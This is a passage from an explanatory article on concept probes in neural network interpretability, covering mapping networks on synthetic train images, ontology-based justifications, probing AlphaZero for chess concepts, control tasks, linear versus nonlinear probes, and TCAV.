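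- Type C is either a mixed train, which has a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon, or a rural train, which has an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagon.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a separate convolutional network for each train type, using 25,000 images per network. Each network classified about 99% of 10,000 test images correctly. The training labels indicated only whether the train was of that type, so the networks received no labels for circles, reinforced walls or empty wagons.

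### Mapping networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call their concept models mapping networks. Each one predicts a single concept from the activations of the main network's dense part, the fully connected layers after the convolutional ones. In the network for Type A, the dense part has 10,480 activations per image.

The smaller of the two mapping networks is a single neuron with a sigmoid output, which makes it a linear concept model, and has 10,481 parameters. The larger has three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons and 104,871 parameters, nearly all in the first layer. That layer computes ten weighted sums of the activations and replaces negative results with zero. The second layer does the same with five weighted sums of those ten numbers, and the last neuron turns the five results into a probability.

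For each of 11 concepts, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained mapping networks on 800 labelled images, used another 200 to choose among them and tested the chosen one on 1,000 more. Half of the images in each set contained the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions with different images.

### Concept models against networks trained from scratch

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then picked the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracy for each main network. They trained mapping networks on the activations and new convolutional networks on the images, using increasing numbers of labelled examples, up to about 1,000. They had 22 designs to choose from for the convolutional networks, all similar to the main networks or simpler.

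The mapping networks were usually more accurate, and their advantage was largest when there were few examples. With 800 training images, their accuracy on the twelve combinations of concept and main network ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%.

The comparison favours the mapping networks somewhat, because it includes only the concepts on which they had done best. The convolutional networks were also a weak baseline, because they started from random weights. An engineer with few labels would probably start from a network already trained on a large, general set of photos. The experiment shows that activations from a network trained on trains are a better starting point than raw pixels, but it doesn't show that they are better than activations from a general image network.

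### How many activations a concept needs

Reading all 10,480 activations takes memory and says little about where in the network a concept is represented. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore devised a search procedure, Input Reduce, that looks for a smaller set:

1. Start with the activations of the layer nearest the output and train a mapping network on them.
2. Rank the activations by how much the mapping network's accuracy depends on them, and discard the lowest 20%.
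3. Train again, and keep a record of the set with the best accuracy on the validation images. If two sets are equally accurate, prefer the smaller.
4. After several rounds without improvement, move one layer back and add all its activations to the best set so far.
5. Stop when a layer brings no improvement, or when there are no layers left.

The table gives the accuracy before and after this search.

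| Main network | Concept | Accuracy with all activations | Activations kept | Accuracy with those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Freight wagon | 93.7% | 453 | 92.6% |
| Type A | War train | 97.2% | 4 | 99.3% |
| Type A | Empty train | 99.4% | 2 | 99.4% |
| Type A | Reinforced car | 99.5% | 4 | 99.3% |
| Type B | Freight wagon | 96.8% | 2,374 | 96.3% |
| Type B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 1,107 | 94.3% |
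| Type B | Long train | 96.7% | 534 | 97.0% |
| Type B | Freight train | 95.2% | 1,247 | 94.9% |
| Type C | Freight wagon | 94.6% | 519 | 95.0% |
| Type C | Rural train | 98.2% | 7 | 99.2% |
| Type C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 14 | 97.5% |
| Type C | Long wagon | 98.1% | 12 | 98.1% |

The search kept 5% of the activations on average, but it kept at most 14 for six of the twelve mapping networks and at least 453 for the other six. Accuracy rose in some cases, most clearly for mixed trains, presumably because the networks had fewer irrelevant activations to overfit to. The search does not guarantee that it finds the smallest adequate set, so the large sets are weaker evidence than the small ones of how many activations a concept needs. Two activations were enough to recognize an empty train, but the freight wagon may need far fewer than the 2,374 that the search kept.

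### Why few labels suffice

A network that learns "passenger car" from 800 raw images must learn to separate the lines of the drawing from the photograph behind them, tolerate missing pixels, and recognize a circle at any position, size and tilt. The main network has already learned much of this from its own 25,000 labels, because it could not have recognized the types of train otherwise. The concept model only has to learn which of the main network's activations go with the concept.

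This last step can take very little data. Suppose a single activation averages 2 in trains with a passenger car and −2 in trains without one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best threshold is 0, which classifies 97.7% of trains correctly. If we estimate the two averages from ten trains of each kind and put the threshold halfway between them, it will typically be off by about 0.2. The expected loss of accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points.

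De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025) that real activations can come close to this ideal. They scored every neuron in a network for Type A trains by how well a linear classifier could predict a concept from that neuron alone. The best 20 neurons for empty trains averaged 99% accuracy, and those for passenger cars, reinforced cars and war trains averaged between 97% and 99%.

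Linear models often need few labels also because they are small. A linear model that applies the same weights at every position of a 256-channel layer, such as AlexNet's fifth, has only 257 parameters, and a few hundred labels can determine them fairly well. Size does not explain the results on trains, though. Even the single neuron had 10,481 parameters and only 800 training images, so it could easily have overfit, and the accuracy on new images must come largely from how clearly the activations separate the two groups. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also stopped training when the results no longer improved, which limits overfitting. After Input Reduce, size is a good explanation for some concepts, because a linear model that reads two activations has only three parameters.

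### Whether a linear model is enough

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that linear combinations of activations are in general insufficient for concepts like those in their study, and present the larger mapping network as an advance on the linear classifiers of Alain and Bengio and of Kim and colleagues. Their results do not test this claim, because they used validation images to choose between the two sizes in each case and the published accuracies are not broken down by size. Some or all of the good results might come from the single neuron.

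The claim is logically true, but how often it matters depends on what the main network has already computed. Suppose three activations indicate whether a train has a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon, respectively, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A linear model can recognize a mixed train by checking whether their sum exceeds 2.5. It can also recognize a rural train, with a suitable negative weight for long wagons.

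A weighted sum of the three features "has a reinforced car", "has a passenger car" and "has a freight wagon" cannot identify Type A trains. A train with none of these features is Type A because it is empty, and a train with all of them is Type A because it is a war train. A train with only a passenger car is not Type A, and neither is one with a reinforced car and a freight wagon but no passenger car. Each feature occurs exactly once among the first two trains and exactly once among the last two, so a weighted sum gives both pairs the same total score. To classify all four trains correctly, that total would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second. A linear model can therefore recognize Type A only if an earlier layer has computed something more specific, such as "war train".

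The later study suggests that the network for Type A computes such features. If one neuron is enough to recognize a war train with about 97% accuracy, a linear model that can use all the neurons should not need hidden layers to do so. This evidence covers four concepts closely tied to the network's task, and does not show whether the same is true of the other concepts.

### Concepts that do not matter for the main task

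Whether a concept model needs few labels depends on the concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected a main network to represent the concepts relevant to its task but not the rest. They defined a concept as relevant to a type of train if there is some situation in which learning that the concept is present establishes the type. For example, a train known only to have a passenger car may or may not be Type A. If it also has a reinforced car, it is a war train and therefore Type A, so "reinforced car" is relevant to Type A. "Open-roof car" is not relevant to any type, because none of the definitions depends on roofs.

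In general, the relevant concepts gave the highest accuracies and the irrelevant ones the lowest. The mapping networks could not extract open-roof wagons from any of the three main networks, even though there were plenty of examples. The probabilities that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues list for the generator imply that about a quarter of wagons have an open roof and about half of all trains include one.

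There were exceptions in both directions. "Long wagon" is relevant to Type B, but the mapping networks recognized it less well there than other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since a network that represents long trains and passenger trains gains nothing from also representing single long wagons. "Long train" is irrelevant to Type C, but the mapping networks could still extract it from the network for that type, because most Type C trains in the collection are long and length was therefore a useful clue in training. Accurate extraction therefore does not prove that a concept is part of the main task's definition, though it can reveal a bias in the training data.

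The 2025 study found a similar pattern in single neurons. In the network for Type A, the best neurons reached an average accuracy of 60% for long wagons, 61% for open-roof cars, 67% for long freight trains and 84% for mixed trains. The first two figures may be due to luck, because De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite selected the best 20 neurons from about two million. If they scored these neurons on the same 400 images they used to select them, luck alone could produce accuracies of around 60%. The 84% for mixed trains is too high to be luck. A mixed train always includes a passenger car, which is relevant to Type A, so a neuron that responds to passenger cars will also predict mixed trains better than chance.

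A failure to extract a concept is harder to interpret than a success. The mapping networks read only the dense part, and the convolutional layers before it may still contain information about roofs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also did not train convolutional networks on the irrelevant concepts, so open roofs may just be hard to learn from 800 images, since they are a small detail in a drawing with missing pixels.

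### Labels that the comparison does not count

The learning curves include only the labels for the new concept. The 800 training and 200 validation images for one concept amount to 4% of the 25,000 used for each main network, but the concept model would not work without those earlier labels. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to inspect an existing network, since its images are already labeled, but the method saves no labels for someone who has no main network and only wants a detector for passenger cars.

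Testing also takes labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 1,000 labelled images to measure the accuracy for each concept, as many as they used for training and validation together. A balanced set of 1,000 needs 500 images that contain the concept, and if the concept occurs in 5% of images, someone has to look through about 10,000 to find them.

In the trains experiment, the generator produced error-free labels along with the pictures, so nobody had to label them by hand. People who label photographs disagree and make mistakes. Patronilo (2025) notes in *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies* that real datasets usually lack labels for such concepts and that producing them takes considerable work. Patronilo instead proposes training a new network in two parts, where the first identifies the concepts and the second uses them to solve the task. This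 method needs no concept labels, but it explains the new network instead of the one already in use.

### Whether the mapping networks respond to the right wagon

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also checked whether the mapping networks rely on features that only happen to correlate with their concepts. They covered one part of an image at a time with a grey square, ran the altered image through the main network and recorded how the mapping network's output changed.

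In one example, the output for "passenger car" dropped when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In another, a train had exactly two freight wagons, the minimum for a freight train, and covering either one changed the output for "freight train". A third train had two long wagons, and the output for "long wagon" fell only when the square covered parts of both. This is correct, because the concept is present if the train has even one long wagon.

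The researchers repeated the procedure with 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and judged the resulting maps fully understandable in 94% of the images. This is encouraging, but it rests on their own visual judgement. The dataset includes bounding boxes for every wagon, roof and load, so they could have measured how often the maps marked the correct place. The test also cannot fully distinguish a mapping network that detects a concept from one that merely follows the main network's answer. If covering a passenger car turns a Type A train into a train of no type, both would react.

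### Justifications from an ontology

The purpose of all these concept models was to justify the main network's outputs in terms that people understand. To do this, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of concepts and rules that relate them. According to *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023), one part of such an ontology contains general statements, such as "every researcher is a person with a PhD title", and the other contains facts about individuals, such as "Bob is a researcher".

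For the trains, the general statements are the definitions of the types and their components, and the concept models supply the facts about each image. One of the examples in de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite concerns a train that the main network had correctly classified as Type B. The definitions alone leave open whether it is a passenger train or a long freight train. The concept models indicated that it was a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. A reasoning program then searched for a smallest set of facts and rules from which "Type B" follows, and found this one:

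- The train is a long train.
- The train is a freight train.
- A train that is both long and a freight train is a long freight train.
- Every long freight train is Type B.

The set is smallest in that the conclusion no longer follows if any line is missing. An image can have several such justifications. For example, a train can be both a war train and a long freight train, for separate reasons.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite evaluated the justifications for each main network on 1,000 images of trains of the relevant type. They counted a justification as correct if the concept models were right about every concept in it. Every justification was correct for 85.5% of the Type A images, 94.2% of the Type B images and 90.6% of the Type C images. Most of the remaining Type A and Type C images had both correct and incorrect justifications. The program found no justification for 3% of the Type B images.

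This measure compares the justifications only with the image, so a separate set of accurate classifiers that read wagons directly from the pixels would produce equally correct justifications without any access to the main network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that a justification need not represent how the network reached its output. They compare the choice of ontology to the choice between Cartesian and polar coordinates, either of which can describe a geometric fact without matching how a person originally grasped it. They consider a plausible justification often good enough. That may be true for a user checking a single classification, but an engineer who needs to predict the network's mistakes needs evidence about the network itself.

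The method also assumes that someone has already written the rules. If there is no ontology, one can learn rules from the concept models' outputs, as Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did in *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (2022).

### Changing a concept inside the network

The 2025 study came closer to such evidence. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite first identified the neurons that best separate images with a concept from images without it. They then ran the network on a new image, but set those neurons to their median activations for images with the concept, or for images without it, and left the rest of the network to run as usual. If the network uses the concept according to the ontology's rules, its output should change exactly when those rules require it. For instance, the output for a train with a passenger car should change to Type A when the altered neurons indicate a reinforced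 car.

For four concepts in a network for Type A, the output matched the ontology in 91% to 100% of the test images, depending on the concept and the kind of change. The researchers altered only 11 to 21 neurons per concept. With 60 labelled images in total, the method succeeded in more than 90% of cases, and using more than about 300 did not improve the results further.

A network can depart from the ontology while its answers remain accurate. Under the rules, "empty train" and "has a passenger car" exclude each other. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite altered images of trains with passenger cars so that the neurons indicated an empty train, a mapping network stopped detecting the passenger car in 95.6% of cases. When they instead inserted a passenger car into empty trains, the mapping network for "empty train" changed its answer in only 2% of cases. They conclude that the network had learned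 the relationship in one direction only. Alternatively, the altered neurons may not feed into the ones that the second mapping network reads. In either case, a justification that relies on the rule in both directions would misdescribe this network.

### Traffic signs and a breed of dog

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also tried the method on photographs. They trained a VGG network on German traffic signs to distinguish four classes, including "road closed" and "end of all restrictions". Using 200 positive and 200 negative examples for each concept, they altered the neurons for "black symbol" and "black band". In 91% to 100% of cases, the output responded as the definitions of the signs required, either changing or staying the same. The black symbol took 148 neurons and the black band 43, possibly because the symbols vary much more than the bands.

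The second test used MobileNetV2, an image classifier that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and a randomly chosen class, the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. The concept was the dog's face, defined by 98 photographs. The network ranked the correct breed first in 70% of the validation images. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered the faces, this fell to 36%. With the faces still covered, setting 109 neurons to the values typical of a ridgeback's face raised it to 64%. The same change corrected the classification of 48% of 329 ridgeback photographs that the network had originally misclassified.

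These results show that a few hundred labels or fewer can be enough to find neurons tied to a concept in photographs. They are weaker evidence that the concept is the intended one. The concept of a ridgeback's face is nearly the same as that of a ridgeback, so the 109 neurons might represent the whole breed, and raising their activations would then push the network towards labelling any image as a ridgeback. Ruling this out would require raising the same activations for photographs of other breeds and counting how many the network then labels as ridgebacks. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do not report such a test for the dogs. The traffic signs provide a better check because they include cases in which the output should stay the same, and it did in at least 97.5% of those images.

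## Chess positions and whether the network or the concept model knows the concept

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from categories that people had chosen, which may explain why their activations match human concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned without such categories or any human games, starting from random weights and improving by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used linear concept models to search the program's activations for human chess concepts, such as king safety and threats.

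AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network receives the board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. They treated each of its 20 blocks as a layer and examined copies of the network saved at many points in a training run of one million steps.

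### Concepts, positions and scores

A concept in this study is a function that assigns a number to a chess position, so a program can produce the labels. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, evaluates a position by adding up terms for features such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues used these terms and the total as concepts, and wrote code for 116 more, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. The approach may be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can write such code reliably, according to an Alignment Forum post about the study, also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

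The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the two answers, which left at least 50,363 training positions even for rare concepts. They then fitted a new linear model for every concept, layer and saved copy of the network, and minimized

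prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero, so the model is sparse. Cross-validation determined λ, the strength of the penalty.

For numerical concepts, the score on the test positions was

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

An r² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. For example, if evaluations have a standard deviation of 2 pawns and the typical error is 1 pawn, r² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy so that 50% scores 0.

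### When and where the concepts appear

Many concepts followed the same pattern. Scores were low for the raw board and the untrained network, and they often stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off, typically after layer 10. Several concepts deviated from this pattern.

| Concept | Scores by layer and training step |
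|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Highest at layer 10 after one million steps |
| Threats | Rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger |
| Material | Fell in the later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Opponent could checkmate in one move | Rose throughout the layers |
| Imbalance (the value of particular combinations of pieces) | Predictable from early layers but not from the last |

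McGrath and colleagues suggest that the layers after this levelling off select moves or compute features that were not on their list. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for such features without human labels. The search kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI agent and that differed from patterns in human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts.

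Games between copies of AlphaZero from different training steps also support this timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared the games before he saw the other results. He judged that the copy from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely, while the copy from step 32,000 evaluated it soundly. The later copy won all 100 games between them. The main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety.

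McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's estimate of the outcome from the concepts. Material and space contributed to the prediction from about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000. When the researchers used only piece counts, the relative values of the pieces settled near the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. The researchers calculated the concept values from the board, so this analysis shows that the network's estimates came to agree with human concepts, but not that the network computes those concepts internally.

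### From a good score to a learned concept

It is tempting to conclude from the scores that AlphaZero has learned what king safety is. The argument would go as follows:

1. A concept model predicts king safety well from a layer's activations, including on new positions.
2. It could not do so unless the layer carried this information in a usable form.
3. The layer would not carry the information in a usable form unless the network had learned the concept.
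4. Therefore the network has learned the concept of king safety.

A good score may partly reflect a different concept that usually gives the same answer. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the concept model's predictions of Stockfish's total score were furthest off. In 12 of them, the concept model favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could recapture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Their explanation is that Stockfish's evaluation can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search extends to cover them, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. If they are right, the activations contain AlphaZero's own evaluation, which agrees with Stockfish's in most positions but is a different concept.

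A concept model's success shows that the layer carries the information in a usable form only if the concept model is weak, which is why Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear. Stockfish's code calculates king safety from the raw board, so a concept model as powerful as that code could succeed on any layer that preserves the position. If a linear model succeeds on new positions, a weighted sum of the layer's activations must at least track king safety.

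But a linear model can sometimes read a concept from a network that hasn't learned it. AlphaZero's input marks the squares of each type of piece on a separate grid, so a weighted sum of the input can count the pawns on each side. Even if a concept model predicts the difference in pawns perfectly from layer 10, that is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to count pawns.

### The raw board and random weights as baselines

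One remedy is to fit the same kind of model to the raw input, and another is to fit it to the same layer of a network with random weights. McGrath and colleagues did both for every concept by including the input as layer 0 and the untrained network as training step 0.

Suppose a linear model predicts king safety with an r² of 0.25 from the raw board, 0.30 from layer 10 with random weights and 0.70 from layer 10 after training. Training then accounts for 0.40 of the final score, and the other 0.30 would have been available without it. For the difference in pawn counts, r² would already be 1 from the raw board, so training could not increase it.

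The random-weight baseline is necessary because even an untrained layer computes many non-linear mixtures of its input. Some of these may be useful, as Alain and Bengio found with an untrained network for handwritten digits. If researchers compared a trained layer only with the raw board, they would also credit training with improvements that an untrained layer can produce.

McGrath and colleagues also interpret these comparisons using information theory, where r² is proportional to a measure of how much information about the concept linear functions can access. A rise above both baselines is therefore evidence that training made king safety more accessible to a linear model. It does not establish that the network has learned the concept or that it uses the information.

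McGrath and colleagues added a third baseline with random labels, which scored zero everywhere. This baseline is useful for finding errors in the evaluation, but it is a poor measure of the concept model's power. They had removed duplicate positions, so no test position occurred in the training set, and even a model that memorized every training label could not have predicted the random test labels.

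### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task with random labels that a concept model can learn by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained concept models to predict from this vector which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word has. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one random tag in all sentences, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb and "quickly" as a noun.

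Grammar is no help with this task. The concept model has to identify the word from its activations and remember the random tag that goes with it. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a model with enough capacity to memorize will do well. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The following results are for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

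| Concept model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its slightly better score is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in a way that a linear model misses. However, the linear model also memorized a good deal, reaching 71.2% accuracy on the control task. Selectivity only indicates what a model could have done, so this does not mean that the linear model solved 71.2% of the real task by memorizing. It may have used quite different information there.

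Selectivity can also change the comparison with random weights. A linear concept model reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained substitute for ELMo's layers, so accuracy alone suggests that training added almost nothing. But control accuracy was 65.2% on the second layer and 75.7% on the untrained network, giving selectivities of 31.4 and 20.6. Individual words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the concept model had less opportunity to look up each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang conclude that it must have relied more on properties ELMo had learned.

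The method assumes that the activations cannot help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Prompting a language model for the tags gave 74.5% accuracy on the control task, 19.8 percentage points below the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, prompting would be the least selective of the methods the paper compared, although another of its tests suggested the opposite. The control task is easier at layers where words are easy to identify, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the concept model. Low selectivity therefore leaves the source of a good score uncertain and does not prove that the concept is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same interpretation.

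A good control task has to offer the same shortcut as the real data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes concept models that predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning lead to success when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a concept model could score well just by recognizing early states. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control models on them. The real concept models had a higher AUROC, the probability of scoring a random positive example above a random negative one, in all 50 cases. The average difference was 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

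In chess, one could assign a random value to each arrangement of pawns around the king and use it for every position with that arrangement. If a concept model learned these values as well as it learned king safety, it might have succeeded on king safety by memorizing common arrangements.

### Linear against richer concept models

Hewitt and Liang's results also give a reason to use richer models. In a harder task, the concept model had to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A bilinear model, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy, and a model with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Their control accuracies were 82.4% and 92.0%, so memorizing might explain the difference. But after Hewitt and Liang adjusted both models to be more selective, the richer one was still more accurate, at 92.8% compared with 91.0%. They infer that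 a bilinear function cannot access some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

The danger of a hidden layer's extra power is that the concept model may partly construct the category it outputs. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of part-of-speech tagging errors, the model with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. The linear model made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the model with a hidden layer found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the activations and combined them itself.

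Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that linear models require too much of the main network. A network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows has to separate the four animals linearly in its last layer, but nothing in its training requires it to separate striped animals from the others linearly. For example, two activations might place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

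Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the straight boundary with regions. The simplest version takes the average closeness of a new picture's activations to the labelled examples with the concept, and subtracts their average closeness to the examples without it. If closeness is e^(−squared distance), a picture at (0.8, 0.9) has a closeness of 0.95 to the tigers and nearly 0 to the zebras, or 0.48 on average. Its average closeness to the lions and cows is 0.03. The difference is positive, so the method labels the picture as striped. In practice, they use a support vector classifier, which does much the same without comparing every new picture with every example. They report that these regions describe how concepts are distributed in activations substantially more accurately than linear models do. The drawback is that a region with a curved boundary has no single concept vector.

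The square is unusually difficult because its four groups lie in one plane. If they don't, which is easily possible in a layer with hundreds of channels, a flat boundary can separate any two groups from the other two. But then a linear model could also separate tigers and cows from lions and zebras, a grouping that has nothing to do with stripes, so its success on stripes might show only that the layer distinguishes four kinds of animal. A region-based model has the same weakness, because it can combine any of the groups. One could test for this weakness by giving each animal a random label, following Hewitt and Liang, or by testing the model on striped things that were not in the training examples.

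Recent results for language models mostly favour linear models. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compares linear models with models that have one hidden layer. Both kinds use activations from eleven families of language models to recognize identity groups, such as ethnic groups, in texts from eight collections. The linear models did better overall, but by only 0.08 standard deviations. The hidden layer helped on two collections and with some language models, including Llama-3.2-1B.

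To find out whether this advantage came from overfitting, Schröder and colleagues trained both kinds of model on one collection and tested them on others. On Jigsaw, their largest collection, the hidden layer raised the average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models with a hidden layer trained on Jigsaw also outperformed the linear ones on all six other collections in this test, by 0.04 to 0.07, so they had learned more than how one collection was labelled. After training on SBIC, a much smaller collection, the hidden layer usually made the results worse. They recommend starting with a linear model and using a richer one only with a large dataset and careful validation. Their comparison does not include control tasks, so even the gains on other collections may reflect what the richer model computed from the activations.

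### Concepts with more than one direction

A concept can need several directions even if a linear model captures it completely. The usual linear model for several categories computes one weighted sum per category, and its answer depends only on the differences between these sums. Three categories give two independent differences, and ten give nine. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a concept such as "part of speech" by a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. The number of directions depends partly on the question, since "is this word a noun?" needs only one.

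They used such subspaces to study when language models learn concepts, much as McGrath and colleagues had done for chess. They examined Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 points in training. For each of 12 concepts, they measured selectivity and how strongly the training objective was acting on the concept's subspace. The second measure uses the gradient of the loss, which indicates how small changes in the activations would affect the error in predicting the next word.

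Suppose a concept has nine directions in a layer with 1,000 activations. A random subspace of that size captures 0.9% of the squared length of the gradients on average. If the concept's subspace captures 3.6%, its enrichment is 3.6/0.9 = 4 and its score is log₂(4) = 2. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues then subtract the score for the subspace of a control task. If that score is 1, the remaining "Concept Energy" is 1, so the concept's subspace has twice the enrichment of the control's.

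Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. Selectivity usually kept rising during training, while Concept Energy rose and fell, for some concepts more than once. A jump in a concept model's score may therefore not mark when the network starts to learn the concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated the common assumption that changes in such scores directly reflect learning. The rise at about 32,000 steps in AlphaZero could likewise be the late result of changes that a linear model could not yet detect.

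## Striped animals and whether a decision depends on a concept

A layer can encode a concept that doesn't affect the main network's output. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that tracks stripes and one that tracks background colour, and the network's score for "zebra" equals the first activation. A concept model would predict background colour perfectly, but changing the second activation would not change the zebra score.

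*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result for language. It compares networks trained on tasks that require a grammatical property, such as verb tense, with networks trained on tasks that do not. Concept models could read the property about equally well from both. A test of whether a decision depends on a concept must therefore involve the network's output. Kim and colleagues developed the best-known test of this kind, TCAV.

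### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

To test whether a network's zebra score depends on stripes, TCAV proceeds as follows:

1. Train a linear concept model for stripes on one layer, with random pictures as the second group. Scale its concept vector to a length of 1 and call it v.
2. Run a photograph of a zebra through the network and compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations of the same layer. The gradient has one number per activation, which indicates how fast the score rises as that activation increases.
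3. Multiply the two vectors to get the concept sensitivity:

   concept sensitivity = gradient·v

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the zebra photographs. The TCAV score is the share of them with a positive concept sensitivity.

For example, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the concept sensitivity is 0.30 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.38. Moving the activations by 0.1 along v would raise the zebra score by about 0.038. If the sensitivity is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

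The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a score of 0.9 could mean that stripes have a large effect or a tiny but consistent one. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Some results matched common sense: red was important for fire engines, and stripes were important for zebras. Others pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had been trained to output gender or race.

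The method can work with few labelled images. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept with an image search engine, and the random pictures needed no labels. TCAV ranked arms as the most important concept, which agrees with earlier visualizations of the network's dumbbell class that included an arm holding the dumbbell.

Researchers using so few examples have good reason to check what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues trained a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, so the vector probably represents business suits to some extent. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore mean that the class depends on suits.

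Many of the published results use a variant called relative TCAV. The vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often similar, so relative TCAV trains the classifier to separate one concept from the others instead of from random pictures. For zebras, it might separate stripes from dots and zigzags. A high TCAV score then means that the network's zebra score rises as the activations become more striped and less dotted or zigzagged, which could partly be because dots lower the zebra score.

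### The significance test

A linear classifier trained on a random set of pictures still produces a vector, and that vector has a TCAV score, which can be extreme. If all the computation after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the sensitivity to a given vector has the same sign for all of them. The score of any vector, including a random one, is then almost always 0 or 1.

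Kim and colleagues train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to determine whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the concept vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

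The test is fairly easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.009. An average of 0.53 would then be highly significant, even though stripes would have a positive effect in barely more than half of cases. The test also uses the same concept pictures in every run, so it cannot detect a problem with those pictures, such as grass behind every striped animal.

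### Captions and eye disease

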